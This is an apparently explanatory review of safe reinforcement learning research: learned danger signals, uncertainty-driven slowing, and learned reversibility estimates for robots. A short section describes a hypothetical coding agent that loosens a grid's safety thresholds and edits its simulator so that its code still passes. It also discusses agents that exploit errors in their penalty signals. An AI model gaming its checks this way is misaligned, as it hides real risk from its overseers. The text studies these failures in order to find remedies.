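The dock robot can measure its distance to the edge, and engineers can turn that distance into a penalty or a speed limit. A camera image of a cluttered room contains no such number, so an agent that relies on the camera has to learn its danger signal from examples. Researchers have used learned signals to make real vehicles slow down in unfamiliar places. But every learned signal is wrong in some situations, and an agent that benefits from a lower signal has an incentive to seek out situations where the signal understates the danger.

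### A model of the moments before a disaster

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) added a learned penalty to a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates Q-values. To stop the Q-network from forgetting past accidents, they trained a second network, the *fear model*, using separate stores of examples that keep every accident. The engineer only has to supply a way to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

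Suppose the dock robot falls on step 100 of a trip and the fear radius is 20 steps. The program puts the last 20 states before the fall in a *danger buffer* and the earlier ones in a *safe buffer*. After every step, the program trains the fear model on a small batch of states, half from each buffer, labelled 1 for danger and 0 for safe. The model's output F(s), between 0 and 1, estimates how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe within 20 steps.

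The penalty enters through the learning target. An ordinary Q-network moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus the best Q-value in the next state, s′. With intrinsic fear, and leaving out discounting, the target becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

If the action causes the catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The penalty weight λ starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching its full value at a step the engineer chooses. Lipton and colleagues found that this gradual increase made training with large weights more stable. An untrained fear model's warnings are more or less random, so a large λ at the start would penalise safe states as heavily as dangerous ones.

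Because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer, F overstates the risk. If 1% of stored states are dangerous, the ratio of dangerous to safe examples in the training batches is 99 times the ratio the robot met. A place where the robot falls on 1% of its visits gets an F of 0.5, and a place with a tenth of that risk still gets 0.09. F can rank states by danger, but an engineer can't set λ to the loss from a fall and assume λF equals the expected loss.

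The agent receives a penalty of λF at each step, which could make a robot hurry. Whether it does depends on the fear model's input. If the input includes speed, F will be high roughly when the robot is on course to reach the edge within the fear radius. With a fear radius of 20 steps of 0.2 seconds each, or 4 seconds, the penalty starts at about 2.5 metres per second when the robot is 10 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away. The learned penalty is then close to a time-to-collision penalty, and the robot can avoid it by slowing down. If the input is a single photograph, F is the same for a parked robot and a fast one, so the robot does best by getting past the edge quickly.

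### What the penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce task reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The best policy under the penalty then earns an average reward per step at most λε below the original optimum.

The proof compares the two policies under the penalised objective. The penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λε, because it is at most λ and applies on a fraction ε of that policy's steps. The policy trained with the penalty is the best one under the penalised objective, so it scores at least as well. Its task reward is at least as high as its penalised score, since the penalty only subtracts.

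This guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and ε is large when the task is close to the danger. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, takes 100 steps and has no time penalty, so the robot's average reward is 0.01 per step. If the van stands near the edge and 10 of the 100 steps are in the danger zone, ε is 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the robot may lose up to 0.05 per step, five times its average reward. If F is 1 throughout the zone, each delivery brings 1 point of reward and 5 of penalty, so the robot won't make the delivery.

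The bound also covers only the reward. It doesn't limit the number of catastrophes, which the researchers studied by experiment.

### A hill, a pole and three Atari games

*Adventure Seeker* is a game that Lipton and colleagues designed to show forgetting. A player stands on a slope and earns more reward per step the higher it is, but falls off if it goes past the top. Each step moves it left or right by 0.01 of the slope's width, plus some random noise. A good policy is to go right below some height and left above it. The ordinary Q-network found such a policy quickly, but with more training it drifted to always going right and kept falling.

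With a fear radius of 5 steps and λ at 40, the agents stopped falling within 14 runs. That λ is so large that the guarantee is almost useless. If the best policy spent more than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone, the guarantee would allow the agent to lose all of its reward.

In *Cart-Pole*, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The ordinary network again settled into a constant rate of failures, and intrinsic fear did far better. Training a network on catastrophic states more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement. The researchers concluded that the agent needs a danger zone around the accidents, because remembering them was not enough.

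In three Atari games, the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5. In *Freeway*, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored a point in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned rapidly. In *Asteroids*, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more and lost fewer lives.

In *Seaquest*, by contrast, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the ordinary one but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy in which giving up lives earns more points. If so, λ was too small. Alternatively, the fear model may have given no warning before many of the deaths. Engineers could distinguish these explanations by checking F just before each lost life, since a high value would mean that the agent accepted the risk and a low value would mean that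 the model missed it.

These experiments are about avoiding danger and provide little evidence on slowing down. In Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, the agent has only two actions, which push equally hard in opposite directions, so it can't choose to push more gently.

### Warnings that came too late

When Lipton and colleagues first trained the Cart-Pole agent with a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model's output was above zero only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent also received a small penalty in mildly dangerous states. The researchers then set the radius to 20.

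They noticed this pattern while looking through individual runs and didn't test it separately. Both good and bad runs used the same short radius, so the radius can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that graded warnings give the agent more to learn from.

A Q-network passes a loss back to earlier states one step at a time. In theory, penalising the five moves before a failure should therefore be enough to lower the value of the moves that led to them, but this takes many updates, and forgetting can undo it. The loss has fewer steps to pass through if the penalty already applies while the agent can still recover.

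The dock robot with the better brakes needs ten steps to stop from 5 metres per second, so a radius of 20 would leave ten more steps for the warning to take effect.

A longer radius also produces more false alarms. If the robot was loading a parcel 20 steps before it fell, the program labels the loading as dangerous. Most loading ends without a fall, so those states are mainly in the safe buffer and F settles at a low value for them, which may produce some of the useful gradation. But a wider danger zone covers more of the robot's ordinary work, so ε rises and the guarantee weakens.

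### Slowing down when the model is unsure

A fear model needs examples of catastrophes before it can learn to predict them, which is a serious drawback if each one wrecks a robot. Kahn and colleagues tried to make the early collisions gentle. Their program predicts collisions from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and it slows the robot down when the prediction is uncertain.

To estimate that uncertainty, they train several neural networks on different random samples of the same data. They also switch off random parts of each network while it makes predictions, which gives further slightly different answers. The predictions should agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. The penalty for a planned movement is

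λ × L(mean + k × spread) × speed²

The mean and the spread (standard deviation) are taken over the networks' raw scores. L is the logistic function, which turns a raw score into a probability, and k sets the weight given to uncertainty.

Suppose the mean score is −3, which L turns into a collision probability of 4.7%. On a familiar floor the networks give the same score, so the spread is zero and the probability stays at 4.7%. On a floor the robot has never seen, the mean might still be −3 but the spread might be 2. The probability then rises to 27% with k = 1 and 73% with k = 2. Under the earlier formula for a penalty on speed squared, a robot whose best speed on the familiar floor is 5 metres per second would slow to 2.1 metres per second on the new floor with k = 1, and to 1.3 with k = 2.

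The program adds the spread before it converts the score to a probability, because the conversion would hide the spread. If the scores range from −12 to −6, the probabilities are all below 0.3%, so the networks appear to agree.

Kahn and colleagues first tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a cylinder at half a metre per second. With k at zero, the quadrotor nearly reached the intended speed but crashed at high speed during training. With k above zero, it crashed at lower speeds, but if k was too large, it never learned to fly at the intended speed.

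To test whether any extra penalty on speed would have had the same effect, the researchers replaced the uncertainty with a constant, which made the program equally pessimistic everywhere. With constants of 0.1, 1 and 10, the drone was no safer and did its task worse. With a constant of 100, it was much safer but far too slow. At that value the predicted probability is practically 1 everywhere, which leaves only a penalty on speed squared that ignores the camera.

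Raising λ without counting uncertainty didn't reduce collisions either, probably because λ multiplies the predicted probability. If the model wrongly puts the chance of a collision at one in a million, making λ 100 times as large raises the penalty only to what it would have been before for a chance of one in 10,000. Counting uncertainty raises the probability that λ multiplies.

### The drone and the car

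The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, using only its camera. Kahn and colleagues began training with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The pilot also took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the program recorded each takeover as a collision. In five repetitions of the experiment, the drone that accounted for uncertainty had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed. It also took longer to approach the intended speed and was still below it at the end.

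The other vehicle was a one-tenth-scale model car that had to drive at 1.2 metres per second without hitting obstacles or walls. It drove for about 15 minutes in each experiment and could crash at full speed. The car that took uncertainty into account had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the one that didn't, and drove about as fast. By the end, both completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision.

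The researchers ran the car experiment only twice with each setting, so a difference of 13% could easily be due to chance. The drone results and the simulated comparison with constant pessimism are better evidence that uncertainty helps.

### A speed limit that rises with confidence

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) tested a related idea on another small car, which learned to drive fast over rough ground outdoors. RACER uses several networks to predict the whole range of future rewards for each action, rather than predicting collisions. It then judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*.

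Suppose ten networks predict the return of a fast turn. Nine predict a certain return of 10, and the tenth predicts an even chance of 10 or of a rollover that returns 0. Averaging their predictions gives a 5% chance of a rollover and an average return of 9.5, close to that of a safe turn. But rollovers make up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, so if the agent scores the turn by the average of that 10%, one network's prediction lowers the score from 10 to 5.

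RACER also has a speed limit that starts low and rises during training, but only as long as going faster scores better on this pessimistic measure. This approach requires a type of action known from the start to be safe, such as driving slowly.

On the real car, RACER had two failures during training, both below 2 metres per second. A standard learning method had four, two of them above that speed. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second compared with 2.92. These counts are small, but simulations with five training runs per method showed a clearer difference:

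| Method | Flat ground: rollovers in training | Flat ground: final speed | Bumpy ground: rollovers in training | Bumpy ground: final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 287 | 5.9 m/s | 363 | 4.2 m/s |
| Self-adjusting penalty on failures | 273 | 5.9 m/s | 315 | 4.2 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 m/s | 100 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.6 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 m/s | 152 | 4.7 m/s |

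Both parts reduced rollovers, and the agents that were careful early on ended up at least as fast. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that frequent crashes distort what a network learns about ordinary driving. Judging actions by the worst tenth of outcomes worked well, but being more pessimistic and judging them by the worst twentieth or less made the cars much slower.

A robot that slows down because it is unsure will, by design, speed up as it gathers data, even where the danger is permanent. The dock robot would therefore still need a penalty for the fall itself.

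### Slowing down for a danger it has never met

An agent can also become cautious in a situation where it has no examples of harm. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards of a simple driving game. The car earns 1 point for each square it moves forward and loses points equal to twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. The researchers then put obstacles on the road and computed new driving policies from the predicted rewards, without giving the networks the reward for a collision there.

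A policy that relied on a single network almost always drove at full speed, because fast driving on the road had only earned points in training. Other policies drew 20 networks at a time and were optimized for the worst few. Some networks had extended the penalty for collisions from the ditch to the road, so these policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

Nobody programmed the car to slow down, but slowing down was the right response because the game's penalty for a collision increased with speed. The game world was tiny and the program had its exact rules of movement, so the result is only a demonstration of the idea.

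### Fear learned from someone else's examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to use examples of danger to teach an agent fear, much as a parent's warning can teach a child to fear a hot stove. They showed a memory network 38 short sequences of an agent approaching danger and 38 of an agent doing something else. The network then compared the learning agent's last three camera images with these sequences. If the images resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough, the agent received a penalty that grew with the resemblance.

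The test was a simulated pavement beside a road. Stepping into the road ended the run without any penalty from the game, and a run could last at most 150 steps. The researchers varied the threshold of resemblance at which the penalty began:

| Penalty | Average length of a run | Average total penalty per run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 115 steps | 0 |
| threshold 0.25 | 129 steps | 6.2 |
| threshold 0.60 | 135 steps | 3.6 |
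| threshold 0.95 | 108 steps | 9.5 |
| older version, always on | 61 steps | 29.6 |

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people react to harmless things as if they were threats. An agent that treats anything that vaguely resembles a threat as dangerous avoids the road and much of the pavement it needs to use. The researchers expected these agents to have the longest runs, but agents with the middle threshold did, although the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

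Long runs are also a poor sign of success. Average task reward was close to zero at every threshold, so the agents mostly survived without reaching the goal. An earlier method by other researchers, which started with a known good policy, had scored 0.77. The experiment shows that a learned penalty can make an agent avoid an ending it was never penalised for, but not that the agent can do its task at the same time.

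The always-on version of the penalty backfired. It compared single images, and the agent lost about half a point per step wherever it was. Stepping into the road stopped the losses, so runs became shorter than with no penalty.

### False alarms and blind spots

A learned signal can miss real harm or give false alarms, and false alarms are harder for training to correct. If the dock robot fails to sense a dangerous spot, it goes there and falls, which gives the fear model a new example. If the signal is wrongly high somewhere, the robot stays away and never collects the safe examples that would correct it, so the false alarm can last indefinitely. Kahn and colleagues give this as one possible reason why their drone stayed below its intended speed, and they warn that an overly pessimistic robot would be "perpetually scared".

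A danger signal with high accuracy on its training examples can still fail in new surroundings. In an earlier study, *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and Heard trained memory networks in an empty simulated room and used them as danger signals in four other small worlds. In a world with moving obstacles, networks with 68% to 95% training accuracy made the agent avoid danger, but one with 100% failed, probably because it had learned details of the empty room. In a world of lava streams, which looked less like the room, a network with 72% training accuracy worked, but ones with 80% and 100% didn't.

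There were few runs at each level, and one network with 100% accuracy worked in another world, so low accuracy isn't a reliable way to get a good signal. Engineers need to test a danger signal in worlds it wasn't trained on.

Uncertainty estimates can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained agents to name handwritten digits or ask for help in return for a small, certain reward. When shown a letter, the most cautious agent asked for help 68% of the time. Most of the letters it tried to name look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *l*. All of the networks had learned the same digits, so they agreed on the wrong answer.

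The agents also need enough ordinary data to be cautious. When the networks had seen only 1% of the digits, preparing for the worst no longer made the agents ask for help more often. The networks hadn't yet learned that asking always gave the same reward, so the reward for asking looked as uncertain as the reward for guessing.

### When the agent is trained to lower the signal

An agent trained with a caution penalty looks for states where the penalty is low. Some of these states are safe, but in others the penalty is low only because the signal is wrong. The agent's search can therefore lead it to the errors described so far, which makes them more serious than if it met them only by accident.

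Suppose the dock robot can choose between many routes, each with a true 5% risk of a fall. Its danger model is right on average, but its estimates are off by about 1 percentage point in either direction (a standard deviation, with independent errors). The robot takes the route with the lowest estimate:

| Routes compared | Lowest estimated risk, on average | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
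| 10 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5% |

The more routes the robot compares, the more it underestimates its risk, even though the model hasn't changed. If the routes also differ in true risk, the search will find some that are safer, so the penalty still helps, but less than the signal indicates. The problem is worse if errors are largest in places the robot rarely visits, or if a route with a wrongly low risk estimate is also a shortcut that earns more reward.

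The theory behind intrinsic fear has a gap at the same point. Lipton and colleagues prove that the reward lost to errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the examples come from the states the trained agent will visit, but training with a penalty is meant to change which states the agent visits. Their appendix allows for a changing policy by adding an error term that grows with the difference between the states the agent used to visit and the ones it visits now.

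A capable agent might also change the signal itself. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an energy grid. Its objective penalizes outages and rewards passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a huge blackout. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes, which hides the added risk.

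This example is hypothetical, and the theorem it illustrates is about objectives in general. The experiments on learned danger signals provide only indirect evidence. The Seaquest scores fit the objection, but an agent that knowingly traded lives for points would have produced the same scores. The memory networks failed because the world had changed, and the agents didn't have to search for the networks' mistakes. An experiment could settle the matter by training agents for longer and longer against one danger signal and checking whether real accidents fall as fast as the signal does.

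### What engineers can do about it

One remedy is to use several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of danger. If five models have independent errors, averaging them raises the lowest estimate among the 1,000 routes from 1.8% to about 3.6%. A penalty on disagreement also discourages the agent from searching where the models have little data. The RACER results support this, since removing model uncertainty raised the number of rollovers by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground. Stachowicz and Levine also describe a rollover that only one of their networks predicted. The average prediction stayed high, but the pessimistic measure dropped immediately. The warning was correct but did not prevent the rollover.

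Comparing several models can't reveal an error they all share, as with the letters that look like digits. Optimisation makes these errors more important, because once the agent avoids every place where the models disagree, shared errors are the main ones left for it to find.

Engineers can also keep collecting new labels. After every round, Kahn and colleagues retrain their collision model on all the data collected so far. If the agent has found a place where the signal is too low, the next round of data will show collisions there. Retraining also weakens the theoretical objection, because Marklund and colleagues assume a fixed objective.

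But each correction may require an accident. That is acceptable for a model car that bumps into a wall at low speed, but driving slowly wouldn't soften the dock robot's fall. The drone experiment suggests a way around this, because it counted the pilot's takeovers as collisions, which let the model learn from near misses. Engineers could do the same on the dock by having a worker press a stop button, or by recording every time the robot had to brake hard. Labels from the stop button would reflect the worker's judgement of danger, including any mistakes.

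Another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues mention stopping training early and keeping the agent's behaviour close to that of an earlier, harmless policy. They prove that even a poor objective can be useful if the agent pursues it weakly enough, but the proof doesn't establish how weakly. Kahn and colleagues' drone had a limit of this kind, because its planner could choose from only 190 straight flight paths at each step. A policy that trains for millions of steps has many more chances to find an error.

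Finally, engineers can leave the signal out of training and use it only as a check while the agent works. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) describes such a check for a simulated car at a crossing. In training, the other vehicles drove at up to 15 metres per second. When they drove faster in later tests, the car had many more collisions without a limit on how uncertain its choices could be. In one test with a vehicle approaching at 23 metres per second, the car's uncertainty was high and the limit prevented a collision.

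The car was never rewarded for keeping its uncertainty low, so it had no reason to learn where the estimate was wrong. But it also doesn't learn to be careful. It may keep running into the limit, and if the limit is removed, it is as reckless as before, like the quadrotor that broke the ceiling rule once its safety filter was off.

Engineers can train the agent with one danger signal and check it with another, built from different data. If the first signal falls during training and the second doesn't, the agent has probably learned to exploit errors in the first. Engineers must keep the second signal out of every decision about training. If they discard each agent that sets it off and keep the one that doesn't, they are also searching for its errors, though more slowly than training would.

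## How can an agent learn which actions cannot be undone?

An agent can often learn from ordinary experience whether an action can be undone, because it only has to find out whether it can get back to where it was. A fear model, by contrast, learns from catastrophes or near misses, which somebody has to recognise first. An agent's experience can be used to train a *reversibility estimate*, a score for how likely it is that an action can be undone, and an engineer can then penalise or block actions that score low. Researchers have trained these estimates by having the agent practise returning to earlier states, having a network guess the order of events, asking people, and counting how often the agent returns.

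### Practising the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to bring the robot back to its starting condition. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high when the robot is close to that condition.

Suppose the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise. Leaving out discounting, its Q-value for an action is its estimated chance of getting back afterwards. The program checks this value before every action of the forward policy. If it is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an *early abort*. With a threshold of 0.4, the dock robot turns back if its next move would leave it an estimated 30% chance of getting home. As the reset policy improves, the aborts happen further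 out, so the robot gradually explores more of the dock. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the program asks a person for a *hard reset*.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without making the task take much longer to learn. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many hard resets as an ordinary agent and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated cheetah on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many and ended up with a higher reward, perhaps because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

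A single network's estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so the researchers usually trained 20 networks and made the program abort if any of them gave a value below the threshold. With a single network, the arm failed to learn its task and still needed many hard resets. But the rule can be too cautious. In the grid world, agents that followed it never solved the task when the threshold was high. The networks also can't predict a trap until the robot has been stuck in that trap or a similar one.

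### Guessing which came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, do without a reset policy. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network can predict the order reliably, this suggests that the change between them is irreversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and shatters. The intact glass always comes before the broken one, so the network can learn to order them correctly every time. A rubber ball bounces back up, so the network can only guess whether a picture of the ball on the floor came before or after one of it in the air.

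The training needs no labels, because the true order of observations is already recorded. The program picks two observations at most a fixed number of steps apart, shuffles them and trains the network to restore their order. The reversibility score of an action that leads from s to s′ is the probability that s comes after s′, given that both occur in the run. A score near 0.5 means the agent moves freely between the two states, and a score near 0 means it goes only from s to s′.

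Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy. A score of 0.05 therefore means the agent returns at most 10% of the time. But an agent that doesn't return may still be able to. To rule that out, they assume the agent takes every action with at least some probability ρ. An action that can be undone in K steps then scores at least ρᴷ/2.

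This bound is very weak for large K. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, the researchers show a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the agent has four possible moves and picks one at random 10% of the time, ρ is 0.025 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. No network could distinguish that from zero, so the method depends on the network generalising from easier cases.

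The network can also wrongly classify an action as irreversible because the agent habitually does things in one order. If the dock robot always visits the charger before the van, the network may learn that driving from the charger to the van is irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose policies keep changing and stay partly random.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that learns from an agent acting entirely at random. It gives each state a score h that tends to rise as time passes. The paper uses kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, to show how a non-random policy can mislead. In a kintsugi workshop, broken vases come before whole ones, so a score learned there would treat breaking a vase as going back in time. Random actions avoid this problem but may never reach the interesting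 parts of a complicated world.

Rahaman and colleagues propose a penalty of

β × max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

where β is the penalty weight. They report that h rises about 100 times as much when 100 vases break as when one does. The penalty resembles a shaping potential, except that the agent never gets anything back when h falls. The resulting caution can therefore last beyond training.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* identifies a case that methods based on temporal order miss. Once a parcel has fallen off the dock and come to rest, the camera images are all identical, so no network can tell their order. The network may recognise the fall itself, but afterwards the parcel looks safely at rest.

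### A penalty or a filter

Grinsztajn and colleagues compare two uses of the estimate. *Reversibility-aware exploration* subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action seems too hard to reverse. *Reversibility-aware control* rejects such an action and samples from the policy again until it draws one that seems reversible enough.

| Task | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart, with no task reward | penalty | the agent reached the maximum of 200 steps |
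| Cross a lawn without being told to spare the grass | penalty | the trained agent kept to the stone path, unlike an ordinary agent |
| Solve 1,000 Sokoban levels | penalty | the agent solved virtually all of them and outscored the same agent without the penalty |
| Balance the pole for up to 50,000 steps | filter on random actions | it lasted all 50,000 steps at the best threshold, and the better of two standard learners managed 2,801 |
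| Cross the lawn | filter | the agent spoiled no grass even during training, but learned more slowly |

The pole and lawn tasks suit the method unusually well because, in both, a good estimate of reversibility is also a good sign of danger. A falling pole is both the main irreversible event and the main way to fail, and the researchers designed the lawn so that its only irreversible change was also the unwanted one.

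Sokoban is a better test of the penalty. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for example because a target is next to a wall. A filter that blocked every irreversible push would make these levels unsolvable. The agent solved them, so it must have accepted the penalty when the task required it.

The filter's threshold involves a similar trade-off. If it is too low, irreversible actions get through, and if it is too high, the agent may be unable to learn its task. Frequent penalties could also lead the agent to end its run early, as the researchers note for the pole.

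### Asking people where the trouble began

People can say directly whether a robot is stuck, but not for millions of states. PAINT, Xie and colleagues' method for teaching robots when to call for help, needs far fewer answers because a stuck robot stays stuck. Every state before a recoverable one must also be recoverable, and every state after an irreversible one must also be irreversible, so a person only has to find the point where the robot became stuck.

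The program uses *binary search* to find the turning point, where the robot becomes stuck. It first queries whether the robot was already stuck halfway through the run. If so, the turning point is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Each answer halves the part left to search, so a run of 25,000 steps takes about 15 answers instead of 25,000.

A classifier learns from these labels to predict which states are irreversible. At every step in such a state, PAINT sets the robot's reward to R_min − ε, slightly worse than the lowest ordinary reward. The program of Thomas and colleagues also penalises every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward for getting stuck is −10. The robot also asks for a reset if the classifier gives less than a 50% chance that the current state is reversible. Until a person carries out the reset, the robot can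 take some random steps to collect more examples of being stuck.

PAINT needed 80 resets in a simulated task with a mug on a table and 124 in one with a peg to insert in a hole, or about one every 25,000 steps. It used 1,021 and 2,083 human labels in those tasks, about 13 and 17 per reset. Both the method of Eysenbach and colleagues and a version of reversibility-aware exploration that could call for help needed many more resets. Those methods use no human labels, however, so PAINT reduces the human work of resetting partly by adding the work of labeling.

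In a maze, the classifier marked everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This helped, because it gave the agent less to explore. If someone moved the goal, the same mistake would keep the agent away from it. If a classifier makes the opposite mistake and treats an irreversible state as reversible, a robot may not recognise that it is stuck, and so won't call for help.

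Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on what such mistakes can cost. If the classifier is never wrong by more than δ, the agent loses at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) ÷ (1 − γ)²

With the numbers above, the best possible total reward is 100, and the bound exceeds 100 once δ reaches about half a percentage point. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for PAINT than the theorem is.

### Counting returns

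The 2025 method in *Learning to Undo* scores each action by how often the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps. The program keeps a separate score Φ for every pair of state and action, and moves it slightly towards 1 after each return and towards 0 after each failure to return in time. The reward becomes

r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ)

Suppose the dock robot pushes a parcel aside, and it has returned to the earlier state after one in five such pushes. Then Φ = 0.2, and with λ = 5 the penalty is 5 × 0.8 = 4. If the robot learned to put the parcel back nine times out of ten, the penalty would fall to 0.5.

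The program also has a *rollback* function. When an action turns out much worse than the agent's Q-value predicted, the program puts the agent back in its previous state. The researchers tested both parts on two small games. In one, the agent walks past a cliff, and a fall subtracts 100 points and sends it back to the start. In the other, a taxi loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. These are averages over 100,000 runs:

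| Version | Falls per run | Cliff score | Illegal actions per run | Taxi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 2.21 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.38 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full program | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

The reversibility penalty made both agents slightly worse. The researchers say this is because it confuses harmless loops with hazards. There may be other reasons, judging by the rules of the cliff game. An agent that walks steadily towards the goal doesn't turn back, so its good moves also get a low Φ. The penalty is then nearly the same at every step, which gives the agent no reason to be careful. Some falls also count as easy to undo. An agent that falls from the square diagonally next to the start can return there in two moves, within the limit of K = 2. With λ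 at 0.6, the penalty was also tiny compared with the 100 points an agent already lost by falling. A larger λ might have had more effect, but it would have magnified the same errors.

Rollback's success is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent apparently became no more cautious and kept attempting illegal moves, which the program erased. In the taxi game, the full program undid 111.5 moves per run, about as many as the ordinary agent's illegal actions, and the scores in the table add up only if an undone move loses no points. Rollback also requires a saved earlier state, which is available in a simulator but not on a loading dock.

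### Seeing a trap and staying out of it

*REVERSAL-BENCH* tested several of these methods in the same setting, where agents had to learn near a trap with nobody to rescue them. The agents of Eysenbach and colleagues and those from *Learning to Undo* both got stuck more often as the trap grew. At the largest size, nearly all runs with Eysenbach and colleagues' agents ended in the trap, but none did in the matching version where the agents could escape it. The test is harsh because these methods normally include some way out, such as a hard reset, but it shows how much they depend on one.

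The benchmark's creators also built a filter that estimates the agent's chance of getting back after an action and overrides actions that score too low. With the trap at a quarter of its full range, the filter cut the share of runs that got stuck from 63% to zero and doubled the success rate to 50%. At half the range, it cut the share that got stuck from 85% to 21%, but no agent reached the goal. At three quarters, it made almost no difference. A filter with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable kept every run from getting stuck, so the failures came from errors in what the first filter had learned.

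Even perfect knowledge didn't help in another task, where a robot arm had to push a cube near the edge of a table. At the second-highest difficulty reported, a learned estimate ranked irrecoverable states as more dangerous than recoverable ones more than 99% of the time. Yet about 71% of runs ended with the cube on the floor, whether the arm had the learned filter, the perfect one or none. The cube started close to the edge and was already sliding outwards, and the arm couldn't reach round to block it. An accurate warning is useful only while the robot can still act on it, and after that the robot can at best call a person.

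### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

Many irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a finished report, and others are the purpose of the task, such as handing over a parcel. With λ = 5, a handover with Φ = 0 loses half of the 10 points for the delivery. A strict filter would never let the robot deliver. Eysenbach and colleagues and Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot can do its task and still get back. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that irreversibility can be good when it permanently removes a risk. For example, the robot might bolt a guard rail to the edge of the dock.

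Some reversible actions do harm before anyone undoes them. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit can drive away in seconds, so the action is rated as almost perfectly reversible, but people may die if a fire breaks out while the robot is there.

An estimate based on temporal order also picks up changes that the agent didn't cause. If there is a clock on the wall of the loading bay, the network can use it to put any two camera images in order, so every action looks irreversible. A filter would then reject every action, and a penalty would be the same at every step, which would make the robot hurry. A draining battery or a colleague loading a lorry can have a similar effect. Relative reachability, an impact penalty, deals with such changes by comparing the world with what it would have been like without the agent's action.

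A reversibility estimate therefore needs to be combined with a measure of harm. If Φ is the probability that someone will undo the action, its expected harm is

Φ × (harm until it is undone) + (1 − Φ) × (harm if it is permanent)

where the harm until it is undone includes the cost of undoing it. With made-up but plausible numbers, and λ = 5 for the simple penalty:

| Action | Φ | Simple penalty | Harm until undone | Harm if permanent | Expected harm |
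|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a finished report | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bolt a guard rail to the edge | 0 | 5 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Push a fragile parcel towards the edge | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 40.2 |
| Park in front of a fire exit | 1 | 0 | 20 | 500 | 20 |

The simple penalty ranks the guard rail as one of the worst actions and the blocked exit as the best. Multiplying the permanent harm by 1 − Φ would correct the guard rail's penalty but would still give the blocked exit a penalty of zero, so the formula must also include the temporary harm.

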